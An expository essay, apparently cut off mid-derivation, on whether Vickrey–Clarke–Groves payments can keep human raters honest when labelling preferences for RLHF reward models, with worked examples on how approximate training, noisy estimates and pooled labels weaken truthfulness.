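# Can VCG payments elicit honest human preference labels when the aggregation behind a reward model is only approximate?

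## How preference labels train a reward model, and how VCG payments reward honesty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments by people, called raters, of which of two responses is better. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels so that it can score any response. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. A rater who cares how the finished model behaves may have a reason to label dishonestly.

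Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments are a standard remedy for dishonest reports. They come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they privately know. A VCG mechanism asks each person how much they value each possible outcome, selects the outcome with the highest total value, and pays or charges each person according to how their report affects everyone else. Nobody can gain by reporting dishonestly, provided that the mechanism finds the outcome with the highest total. Training a language model finds that outcome only approximately, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee would hold if developers paid raters this way.

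### From labels to a trained model

Developers start from a language model trained to predict text and first fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Good examples are expensive, and a single correct answer can't easily capture a quality such as tone or harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is the main reason for collecting preference labels. The paper's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and the label records that choice but not how much better the second answer was.

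To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the value of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then a logistic function of the difference between the two values:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is one half. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 percent. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for the function $r$ that makes the observed labels most probable. If raters prefer one response to another in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting gap for that pair considered alone is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities,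 so the labels determine only the differences between scores.

In practice, $r$ is a large neural network. Developers often build it by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. The network can therefore score responses that no rater has seen, which the next stage requires.

In that stage the developer trains the language model, written $\pi$, to produce high-scoring responses without drifting far from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

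$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\tau$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the language model tends to exploit errors in the reward model and produce high-scoring but badly written text. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\tau = 1$, and about 148 times as likely when $\tau = 0.2$.

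Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real language model, because it involves a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate it, traditionally with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and changes the model in small steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the labels in one stage, but it uses the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

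The standard fit also treats all labels as if they came from one person with one reward function. But raters differ in expertise, attention and values, so pooling their labels settles their disagreements by a kind of vote.

### What a rater could gain by misreporting

Participants may try to bias a procedure that settles their disagreements. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a private reward function and assume that the rater wants the final model to score well on it. Such a rater might, for instance, systematically mislabel comparisons to amplify narratives that suit their views. Lying here means labelling the whole batch of comparisons as someone with different preferences would.

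*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Each rater divides a weight of 1 between two answers. All raters but one put 0.2 on the first answer and 0.8 on the second, while the last rater mildly prefers the first and would honestly report 0.6 and 0.4. The developer takes the lowest weight that anyone gave to each answer and rescales the two numbers to sum to 1. Honest reports produce one third and two thirds. If the dissenter instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is 0.6 and 0.4, which is the dissenter's own opinion. Taking the minimum gives one person unusual influence, so the size of this effect should not be generalised. Under a plain average of ten raters, the same dissenter could claim complete certainty and move the first answer's weight only from 0.24 to 0.28, though that is still closer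 to the dissenter's true 0.6.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a more general result in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. In their setting, each group reports an entire reward model to a company, which then trains one language model to maximise the groups' total value minus a penalty for drift. If the company charges nothing, any group that prefers some responses to others, and values every response at least a little, gains by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. The understatement makes that response rarer and the ones the group likes more common.

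All three papers assume that participants care about the finished model, which may not be true of raters paid by the hour to label comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, ideological motives and strategic behavior as possible sources of bad labels. VCG payments address the last two, where raters know what they prefer but have a reason to report something else.

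### Values, payments and the proof

The simplest VCG mechanism is an auction of a single item. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares three ways of running one. If the seller gives the item away to whoever claims to value it most, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays their own bid, bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. In William Vickrey's 1961 auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the second bidder wins and pays 4. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them.

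The notation for the general case follows *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011). Participant $i$ privately assigns a value $v_i(o)$ to each possible outcome $o$, such as a candidate model that a developer could release. Values are measured in money because a ranking alone cannot show how much a person prefers one outcome to another. The participant reports a value function $w_i$, which may differ from $v_i$. The mechanism then selects an outcome and pays the participant $p_i$, which is negative if the participant is charged. Each participant tries to maximise their utility, $v_i(o)+p_i$. Social welfare is the sum of all participants' values for the outcome, $\sum_i v_i(o)$. A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others report, even if they all lie.

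A VCG mechanism selects an outcome $o^*$ that maximises the reported total $\sum_i w_i(o)$, and pays each participant

$$p_i \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(o^*) \;+\; h_i(w_{-i})$$

The first term is the value the other participants report for the selected outcome. The second term, $h_i$, can be any function the designer chooses, as long as it depends only on the others' reports, $w_{-i}$.

The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. Suppose the mechanism selects outcome $o$. Adding the payment to the participant's true value gives a utility of

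$$v_i(o) \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(o) \;+\; h_i(w_{-i})$$

The participant's report cannot change the last term. They therefore want the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which is the total of their own true values and everyone else's reported values. The mechanism selects the outcome that maximises the total of all reported values. If the participant reports $w_i = v_i$, the two totals are identical, so the mechanism picks the outcome that is best for them. Any other report leads to some outcome in the same set, so it can do no better. This argument holds even if the others are dishonest, but it requires the mechanism to find the true maximum. If the mechanism uses a heuristic that sometimes misses the maximum, a participant can sometimes gain by lying.

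### Three raters and three models

Suppose a developer must choose one of the candidate models X, Y and Z, and three raters, Ana, Ben and Cy, value them in dollars as follows.

| Rater | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Cy | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 14 |

Y has the highest total, although it is nobody's favourite. If the developer trusted the reports and paid nothing, Ana could claim that X was worth 17 dollars to her. The totals would become 19, 18 and 14, so the developer would choose X. Ana would get 10 dollars of value instead of 7, but true welfare would fall from 18 to 12.

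The usual choice of free term, due to Edward Clarke, removes the temptation. It sets $h_i$ to minus the highest total that the other participants could have reached without participant $i$. Each person then pays for the loss that their presence causes to the rest:

$$\text{charge}_i \;=\; \max_{o}\sum_{j\neq i} w_j(o)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i} w_j(o^*)$$

Without Ana, the best model for Ben and Cy would be Z, worth 14 to them. With Ana, they get Y, worth 11 to them, so Ana pays the difference of 3.

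| Rater | Best total for the others | Others' total at Y | Charge | Value of Y minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 (Z) | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 12 (X or Y) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Cy | 13 (Y) | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Ben and Cy pay nothing because Y would still be a best choice if either of them left. Suppose Ana now tells the same lie, claiming that X is worth 17 to her. X is still chosen, but Ben and Cy together value it at only 2, so her charge rises to 14 − 2 = 12. The model is worth 10 to her, so she loses 2 dollars, whereas honesty would have gained her 4. If she claims 15 instead, Y is still chosen and her charge stays at 3. Whatever Ana reports, she ends up with −2 if X is chosen, 4 if Y is chosen and 0 if Z is chosen. Each of these is the group's total value for that model, from the first table, minus 14, so Ana does best exactly when the group does.

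This protection applies only to raters acting alone. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, notes that VCG is vulnerable to collusion and to one person posing as several. In the example, if Ben and Cy each report 20 for Z, the total for Z becomes 40 and the developer chooses it. Ben's charge is zero because Cy's inflated report already makes Z the best choice without him, and Cy's charge is zero for the same reason. Both get Z, which they prefer to Y, without paying anything, while Ana gets nothing. A single rater with two accounts could do the same.

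Few people would take a labelling job that charged them for their opinions, so the developer can use the free term to pay them instead. This term can be any sum that does not depend on the rater's own report. Suppose each rater is promised a flat fee of 12 dollars, less the VCG charge. Ana then earns 9 dollars, and Ben and Cy earn 12 each. If Ana lies to get X, her wage drops to zero. Including the value of the outcome to her, she gets 10 dollars by lying and 16 by being honest, as before. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, presented the payments as compensation from the start. He considered the head of a large firm who relies on messages from the managers of its separate units, each of whom may gain by sending false information. His compensation rules add to each unit's own earnings and require the head to know only what the managers report.

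The total payment to raters can be large. With the free term set to zero, Ana, Ben and Cy would receive 11, 12 and 13 dollars, a total of 36 dollars for a decision worth 18 to them. The flat-fee version still costs 33 dollars. The developer can offer smaller fees if it accepts that some raters may end up owing money. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose such costs through taxes, or that a large AI company could use negative payments.

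### Applying the payments to a training run

In a real training run, the outcomes are all the language models that training could produce, and a rater's value for a model is the average value of its responses to that rater. Sun and colleagues write the training objective as the sum of the groups' values, weighted by group size, minus a divergence penalty like the one above. The textbook VCG formula includes only participants' values, so they add the penalty to the other groups' values when computing each payment, treating it as one more participant whose report is already known. The proof then works as before, again provided that training reaches the maximum of the objective. Their groups are customers sharing the cost of a model, so it makes sense to charge them. A developer hiring raters would also pay them a fee.

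Raters' reports are harder to fit to VCG, which needs a money value for every outcome, whereas a preference label is a single choice between two responses. Part of this gap is easy to close, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point and Clarke's rule doesn't need one. If Ben added 100 dollars to all three of his values, the choice of model and every charge would stay the same.

The units of the reward scores are a bigger problem. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently a rater picks one response over another, not how much they would pay to get it. If the developer fits a separate reward model to each rater, one who picks the same side 99 times in 100 gets a gap of about 4.6, while one who picks it three times in four gets about 1.1, even if the second would pay far more for the response they prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward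 behind a rater's labels is also the rater's utility. A developer who wanted to pay raters by the VCG formula could not simply assume this and would need a way to convert each rater's scores into dollars.

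## Why the guarantee fails when the optimum is replaced by a heuristic

When the outcome with the highest total value takes too long to compute, a designer can use a heuristic, a faster procedure that usually finds a good outcome but may miss the best one. The simplest way to try to preserve the incentives is to apply the VCG payment formula to whatever outcome the heuristic selects. Nisan and Ronen call the result a VCG-based mechanism. They found that participants can usually gain from some lie, and they identified the algorithms that are exceptions.

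### When a lie pays

Write $k(w)$ for the outcome that the algorithm selects when the participants report $w=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$. The expression for participant $i$'s utility in the truthfulness proof holds for any algorithm, good or bad:

$$u_i \;=\; v_i(k(w)) \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k(w)) \;+\; h_i(w_{-i})$$

The first two terms add up to the participant's mixed total, which is the participant's true values plus the values everyone else reports. The participant's report cannot change the last term, so lying benefits the participant exactly when it leads the algorithm to an outcome with a higher mixed total than honesty would. The gain equals the difference between the two totals.

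If the algorithm always finds the optimum, an honest report already maximizes the sum of the annotator's true value and the others' reported values. With a heuristic, misreporting can raise that sum, but by no more than the optimality gap, which is the sum at the best outcome minus the sum at the outcome selected under honest reporting. Arguments that near-truthfulness is good enough rely on this bound.

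In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cy's values for models X, Y and Z add up to 12, 18 and 14 dollars respectively. Suppose the developer has no time to evaluate every candidate, so it shortlists only the models that at least one rater ranks first and picks the one with the highest total. Ana ranks X first, while Ben and Cy both rank Z first, so Y is not shortlisted. If all three report honestly, the developer picks Z, with a total of 14 dollars.

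Z is worth nothing to Ana. Y is worth 7 dollars to her, but she can get it onto the shortlist by reporting 11, just above her 10 for X. The reported totals are then 22 for Y and 14 for Z, so the developer picks Y. To calculate her payment under Clarke's rule, the developer runs the same procedure without her, which selects Z, worth a total of 14 to Ben and Cy. They get only 11 from Y, so Ana pays the difference of 3. She gains 7 − 3 = 4 dollars by lying, compared with nothing if she had reported honestly.

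Ben and Cy both prefer Z to Y, yet either of them could gain by telling a similar lie alone:

| Rater | Honest report, Z chosen | Lie that puts Y first, Y chosen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 − 0 = 0 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 8 − 6 = 2 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 4 |
| Cy | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

Each entry is the rater's true value for the model minus the charge. Ben gives up 2 dollars of value but saves 6 dollars in charges. Cy receives 3 dollars instead of paying a charge, which could not happen if the developer found the true optimum. Each of the three raters gains 18 − 14 = 4 dollars, as the formula predicts. The payments still deter lies that lower the mixed total, such as Ana's earlier claim that X is worth 17 dollars to her.

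*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, 1999) studies the same problem in auctions where people bid on bundles of items. The seller looks for the division of the items with the highest total value, but the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of items. Two bidders and 30 items already allow more than a billion. The paper considers a greedy algorithm that sorts the bids by price per item, highest first, and accepts each in turn unless it overlaps with one already accepted. In one example, Red bids 10 for item *a*, Green bids 19 for *a* and *b* together, and Blue bids 8 for *b*. Red offers 10 per item and Green 9.5, so the algorithm accepts Red's bid, rejects Green's and then accepts Blue's. The accepted bids total 18, while Green's bid alone would have given 19.

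Under Clarke's rule Red owes 11, because without Red, Green would have won a bundle worth 19, while with Red the others get only Blue's 8. If the item is worth 10 to Red, bidding honestly loses Red a dollar. If Red bids 9 instead, Red falls behind Green, wins nothing and pays nothing, and the algorithm then finds the best division. The example also shows that an honest bidder can lose money by taking part, which cannot happen under exact VCG with Clarke's rule in such an auction.

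A participant who knows that honesty may not be best still has to decide what to report. Nisan and Ronen give the example of an auction that sells one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. The item is worth 2 million dollars to Alice, 1.7 million to Bob and 1 million to Carol. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays 1 million. Alice would therefore do better by bidding below Bob, Bob would then want to bid lower still, and Carol might end up with the item. No bidder has a bid that is best regardless of what the others do, so the outcome depends on what the bidders guess about each other.

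### Algorithms that search a fixed set

The shortlist procedure creates an incentive to lie because the raters' own reports determine which models are on the shortlist. Suppose the developer had decided before seeing any reports to consider only X and Z. With honest reports, the developer would still choose Z, and welfare would still be 4 dollars below the best. But no report could add Y to the shortlist, and Z has a higher mixed total than X for every rater, so no rater could gain by lying.

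Nisan and Ronen call an algorithm maximal in its range if it always selects the best outcome, according to the reports, of all those it can select. This set of outcomes does not depend on the reports. VCG payments therefore make honest reporting the best strategy, because the mechanism is an ordinary VCG mechanism for a smaller problem limited to those outcomes. The shortlist procedure is not maximal in its range. It selects Y for some reports, so Y belongs to its range, but it does not select Y when the raters are honest and Y has the highest total.

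In an auction, for example, a simple rule gives all the items to whoever reports the highest value for the whole collection. This rule is truthful and takes almost no computation. With $n$ bidders, it achieves at least $1/n$ of the best possible total value, because some bidder gets at least that much value in the best allocation and would value the whole collection at least as highly.

Whether an approximation preserves truthfulness depends on what it simplifies. *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2006) compares two shortcuts for selling a large number of identical items. Rounding the values that bidders report can get within any chosen percentage of the best total value in a reasonable time, but the resulting algorithm is not maximal in its range, so VCG payments no longer make honesty the best strategy. Selling the items only in large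 blocks, which rounds the quantities instead, preserves truthfulness because the bids don't affect which divisions into blocks are available. However, even with suitably chosen blocks, the best division may be worth only half the true optimum. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that when bidders can have arbitrary values, no truthful VCG-based mechanism can guarantee more than half without an impractical amount of communication.

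### Why almost nothing else works

Nisan and Ronen's main theorem is that, in combinatorial auctions, VCG payments are truthful essentially only with algorithms that are maximal in their range. The utility formula proves only part of this result, namely that in a truthful mechanism no participant can raise their mixed total by changing their own report. An algorithm could meet this condition for a given set of honest reports and still miss a better outcome that could be reached only if several participants changed their reports together.

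For instance, suppose the developer picks the model that most raters rank first and breaks ties alphabetically. If everyone reports honestly, Z wins with two first-place rankings. Ana cannot change that alone, and if Ben or Cy stops ranking Z first, X wins, with a mixed total of 12 instead of 14. So no rater can gain by being the only one to lie, although Y would be better for the group. The mechanism is still not truthful, because truthfulness requires honesty to be each rater's best choice whatever the others report. If Ben reported a value of 9 for Y, Cy's honest report would create a three-way tie, which X would win, and Cy's mixed total would be 12. If Cy ranked Y first as well, Y would win and Cy's mixed total would be 21.

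Nisan and Ronen prove by contradiction that a profitable lie of this kind must always exist. They suppose that a VCG-based auction is truthful but its algorithm is not maximal in its range. Then for some values $v$ the algorithm does not select $y$, the best division in its range, and for some other reports $w$ it does. They construct a third set of reports, $z$, in which each bidder reports the same values as in $v$, except for claiming one enormous value for every bundle that contains their share of $y$.

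Now let the bidders switch from $w$ to $z$ one at a time. The algorithm must keep selecting $y$. To see why, suppose it selected a different division when the first bidder switched.

- A bidder whose true values are $z_1$ could bring back $y$ by reporting $w_1$. For honesty to be best, the new division must have a higher mixed total than $y$.
- The new division must also include the first bidder's whole share of $y$, or this bidder would lose the enormous value. The bidder values both divisions equally, so the improvement must come from the other bidders.
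- A bidder whose true values are $w_1$ would then also gain from the new division, since it gives them at least as much as $y$ did and is better for the others. This bidder could obtain it by falsely reporting $z_1$, so the mechanism is not truthful after all.

The same reasoning applies to every later switch, so the algorithm selects $y$ when all the bidders report $z$.

Next, we move the bidders from $z$ back to $v$ one at a time. Throughout, $y$ has the highest total in the range, because it has the highest total under $v$ and the enormous claims raise its total by at least as much as any other division's. If the algorithm stopped selecting $y$ when a bidder returned to $v_i$, a bidder with true values $v_i$ could report $z_i$ instead, get $y$ back and gain. So the algorithm must still select $y$ when everyone reports $v$, which contradicts the assumption that it does not.

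The proof excludes the rare reports for which two divisions have exactly the same total. As *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2014) explains, the conclusion is therefore that the algorithm of a truthful VCG-based auction must achieve the same total on every input as some algorithm that is maximal in its range, though the two may choose differently between tied divisions.

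The theorem proves that lying is profitable for some combination of values and reports, but not that such combinations are common or that a bidder could recognise one.

### What truthful heuristics give up

Nisan and Ronen call an auction reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. They prove that a truthful VCG-based auction cannot be reasonable unless it always finds the optimum. If it sometimes misses the optimum, the fixed set of allocations it optimizes over must leave out some division of the items. Suppose each bidder wants exactly the bundle that this missing division would give them. No two bidders want the same item, but the auction cannot choose the division that satisfies them all, so at least one bidder misses an item that nobody else wants.

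Nisan and Ronen expect that most natural methods, such as greedy algorithms and local search, would find the best division in such an easy case. If so, these methods are reasonable but not optimal, and VCG payments cannot make them truthful.

The corresponding result for minimising costs is more severe. Suppose a network operator can send a message over either of two links, whose owners privately know that their costs are 10 and 12 dollars. The operator's algorithm picks the 12-dollar link. If its owner could make the algorithm switch by reporting a cost of 1,000 dollars, the true cost of sending the message would fall from 12 to 10 dollars, and under VCG payments the owner would gain the 2-dollar difference. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep using this link however high a cost its owner reports. Nisan and Ronen prove that for a wide class of problems, including finding the shortest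 path through a network, a truthful VCG-based mechanism either always finds the cheapest solution or sometimes picks one that costs arbitrarily more.

In auctions, the loss is limited but can be large. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-Based Mechanisms for All Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) considers bidders for whom an extra item is worth less the more they already have. An algorithm that ignores incentives can guarantee about 63 percent of the best total with a practical amount of communication. If the algorithm must be maximal in its range, the guaranteed share shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of items. Nobody has found a deterministic truthful mechanism with practical communication that guarantees more. Qiu and Weinberg show that none exists if bidders can only be asked what particular bundles are worth to them, but the general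 question is open.

Changing the payment formula sometimes helps. Lehmann and colleagues show that their greedy auction becomes truthful if every bidder wants only one bundle and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Red would then pay 9.5 for an item worth 10. But they also prove that no payment formula can make the greedy algorithm truthful when bidders are interested in more than one bundle.

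The proof uses only two bidders. Red bids 10 for item *a*. Green bids less than 10 for *b* alone and also bids on *a* and *b* together. The greedy algorithm gives Green both items if Green's bid for the pair is more than 20, and only *b* if it is less. Green's price for either result cannot depend on Green's own bids, or Green would submit whichever bids made it lowest. The extra price for adding *a* is therefore fixed.

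If the pair is worth just over 20 to Green and *b* alone just under 10, Green gets both items by reporting honestly. Green would then gain by lying unless the extra price for the pair over *b* alone is at most about 10. If the pair is worth just under 20 and *b* alone is worth nothing, Green gets only *b* by reporting honestly, and would gain by lying unless the extra price is at least about 20. No extra price satisfies both conditions.

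### Weights and a penalty for drift

The training objective that Sun and colleagues use is a weighted sum of values minus a penalty for drift. Nisan and Ronen extend their results to objectives of this form:

$$g_a(w,o) \;=\; a_0(o) \;+\; \sum_i a_i\, w_i(o)$$

The weights $a_i$ are positive, and $a_0$ is any function of the outcome that does not depend on the reports. In regularised training, $a_0$ is minus the drift penalty. The matching payment for a selected outcome $o$ is

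$$p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{a_i}\Big(a_0(o) \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\, w_j(o) \;+\; h_i(w_{-i})\Big)$$

Adding $v_i(o)$ gives the participant a utility of $1/a_i$ times the sum of a constant and the whole objective, computed from their true values and the others' reports. The earlier arguments then hold with this objective in place of welfare. Honesty is best if the algorithm maximises the objective exactly over a fixed set of outcomes, and in combinatorial auctions this condition is again almost necessary. For cost problems, the algorithm must again be either optimal or sometimes arbitrarily bad.

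When the objective includes a penalty, a rater gains only from lies that improve the developer's full objective. Suppose the developer uses the shortlist procedure, Y has a drift penalty of 3 dollars, and X and Z have none. Y's net total is then 15 and Z's is 14, so Ana's lie gains her 1 dollar instead of 4. If the penalty is 5 dollars, Y's net total is 13, and the same lie costs her 1 dollar. The gain also depends on the rater's weight. A rater with a weight of one half gains 2 dollars for every dollar a lie adds to the objective.

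### From private bundles to one shared model

The theorem about combinatorial auctions assumes that bidders care only about their own bundles, that their values can be arbitrarily large, and that the algorithm is deterministic. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the result holds for bounded values or randomised algorithms. Training a language model departs from all three assumptions, because all the raters share one model, nobody would pay an unlimited amount for it, and training usually involves random sampling.

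The utility formula needs none of these assumptions. It applies to a shared model as well as to a bundle of goods, and with a randomised algorithm it holds on average. The argument that a perfect search over a fixed set is enough for truthfulness also carries over. To show that a particular training procedure is not truthful under VCG payments, one needs only a case where a rater's misreport leads to a model with a higher mixed total than truthful reporting would.

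The converse, that only algorithms which are maximal in their range can be truthful, takes more work. In an appendix to their 2006 paper, Dobzinski and Nisan prove a version for any set of outcomes, shared or private, under two conditions:

- Arbitrarily small changes in the participants' values can remove all ties between outcomes.
- For any outcome and any two value functions that a participant might have, there is a third possible value function that favours this outcome more than either of them. Moving to it from either one must raise the value of this outcome by at least as much as the value of any other.

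Both conditions hold if the developer chooses from a finite list of models and a rater may value each model at any amount from, say, 0 to 100 dollars, regardless of how they value the others. To favour Y, the rater can report 100 for Y and 0 for every other model. The theorem therefore applies to a shared model, even with bounded values. The counterpart of the result about reasonable auctions is that the developer will never choose a model outside the range, even if every rater ranks it first. The result about costs does not carry over, because it assumes that each participant's costs depend only on their own part of the solution.

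The second condition can fail when a rater's value for a model is the average value of its responses. Suppose that, on a single prompt, one model always gives answer A, another always gives answer B, and a third gives each answer half the time. The rater's value for the third model is always midway between the values for the other two. It can rise by at least as much as both of those values only if all three rise by the same amount, which leaves the rater's preferences unchanged. So if two value functions represent different preferences, no third value function can meet this requirement relative to both. This problem is hard to avoid because language models normally give many responses some probability. In this case, proving that truthfulness requires a fixed range would take a separate argument.

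How far a different payment formula could help also depends on which values participants can have. *Towards a Characterization of Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* cites a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts that applies when there are at least three outcomes and participants may value them in any way. Every truthful mechanism must then maximise a weighted sum of values plus a fixed term, like the objective above. For a shared model with unrestricted values, no payment rule could make a heuristic truthful if it does anything else. Auctions leave more room for other truthful mechanisms because bidders care only about their own bundles, which restricts their possible values. Averaging over responses also restricts values, so Roberts's theorem does not settle that case either.

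*Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dughmi and Vondrák, 2018) describes a randomised counterpart to searching a fixed set of outcomes. The designer fixes a set of lotteries over outcomes, finds the lottery with the highest expected total and draws the outcome from it. With suitable payments, honesty then maximises each participant's expected utility. Researchers have designed mechanisms for combinatorial auctions that have this property but work differently. For public projects, where the designer chooses a limited number of projects that everybody shares, it is unclear whether other mechanisms could do better. Dughmi and Vondrák prove a partial result that any mechanism that makes honesty best on average can be converted into one that comes close to choosing the best lottery from a fixed set, with the same welfare guarantee. They use this result to show how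 hard it is to approximate the best shared outcome while keeping participants honest, which matters for attempts to redesign the algorithm.

A developer could avoid part of this uncertainty by fixing the random seed before collecting labels. Training would then be a deterministic function of the labels, and the results for deterministic algorithms would apply wherever their conditions on values hold.

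## Which steps of reward modelling are approximate, and which of them break truthfulness

A developer who trained a model on preference labels and paid raters by the VCG formula would depart from exact VCG in four ways. The developer would estimate raters' values from a limited number of noisy labels, pool those labels into one reward model, search imperfectly for the best language model, and approximate the extra training runs needed to calculate the payments. Pooling undermines truthfulness the most, because the developer then maximises something other than social welfare, and even perfect training would not restore the guarantee of truthfulness. Imperfect search usually removes that guarantee too. Noisy estimates weaken it, while approximating the extra runs can leave it intact.

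### An exact mechanism for raters' opinions

Park and colleagues designed a mechanism that avoids all four problems, though it covers only part of the process. As in their example of the lone dissenter, raters give every answer a probability instead of picking one. Write $P_i$ for rater $i$'s report and $d$ for a measure of the distance between two opinions. The developer selects the pooled opinion $\hat p$ with the smallest total distance from the reports, and charges each rater for the extra distance that their report causes the others:

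$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\sum_i d(P_i,p),\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,\hat p)-\min_{p}\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,p)$$

This is Clarke's rule with pooled opinions as the outcomes. A rater values a pooled opinion at minus its distance from their true opinion. Park and colleagues point out that gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps, can solve both minimisation problems. The truthfulness proof therefore applies.

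For example, three raters might give the first answer weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the distance is the squared difference between weights, the pooled weight is the average, one third. With an honest report, the first rater loses 0.071 from the gap between the result and their opinion, and pays a charge of 0.036, for a total loss of 0.107. If they instead claimed to be certain of the first answer, with a weight of 1, the pooled weight would rise to 0.47. The distance from their true opinion would fall to 0.018, but the charge would rise to 0.142, for a total loss of 0.160.

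The guarantee covers only the steps up to the pooled opinion. The developer then draws a label at random from the pooled probabilities and trains the language model on it with DPO. The mechanism assumes that raters care how close each pooled opinion is to their own, not how the finished model behaves. It also assumes that a given distance is worth the same amount of money to every rater. In ordinary preference labelling, raters don't report probabilities, and there is no common monetary value for distance.

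### Estimating values from noisy labels

If a rater compares the same two responses 100 times and picks one of them 75 times, the estimated Bradley–Terry gap between them is 1.1. The standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share that one response wins. That gives 0.23, so the true gap could easily be 0.7 or 1.5. If the rater picks the same response 99 times, the estimated gap is 4.6 and the standard error is about 1. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons with nearly certain results contain little information about the size of the gap. Raters seldom judge one pair so many times, so the reward model has to infer most gaps from labels on other responses.

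Errors in the developer's estimates of the other raters' values need not give a rater a reason to lie. The VCG proof holds whatever the others report, so it also holds when the developer misjudges their values, provided that the developer uses the same estimates to choose the model and to compute the payments. But a rater can gain by lying when the developer's estimate of that rater's own values is wrong. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cy, Z is worth 8 dollars to Ben. Suppose that noise in his labels makes the developer's estimate 5 dollars too high or 5 dollars too low, with equal probability, and that all the other estimates are correct. If Ben is honest, the estimated total for Z is 19 or 9, against 18 for Y, so the developer chooses Z half the time. Ben's mixed total, which is his true value plus the others' reported values, is then 14 or 18, an average of 16. If he labels as though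 Z were worth only 6 dollars to him, the estimated total for Z is 17 or 7, so the developer always chooses Y and Ben gains 2 dollars on average.

The error in this example averages zero, but it still makes lying profitable. Ben would need to know how noisy the estimates are to exploit it. Sun and colleagues prove that the gain from such a lie is at most proportional to the largest error, so the mechanism remains approximately truthful despite the noise.

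Their result assumes that the noise is independent, and common techniques for making better use of scarce labels can violate this. For instance, the personalised reward models of Park and colleagues share a representation of responses learned from everybody's data. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use the labels collected so far to choose the next comparison or rater. With either technique, Ben's labels can change the values the developer attributes to Ana, and his payment depends on those values. He could then gain by distorting the estimates of what other people want, which exact VCG makes impossible.

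### Pooled labels act like a Borda count

The standard method fits one reward model to everybody's labels instead of estimating each rater's values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats another option, averaged over all the others. The result assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score.

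The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry fit works. At the best fit, the scores $\hat r$ predict exactly as many wins for each response as it actually had:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}}\;=\;\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

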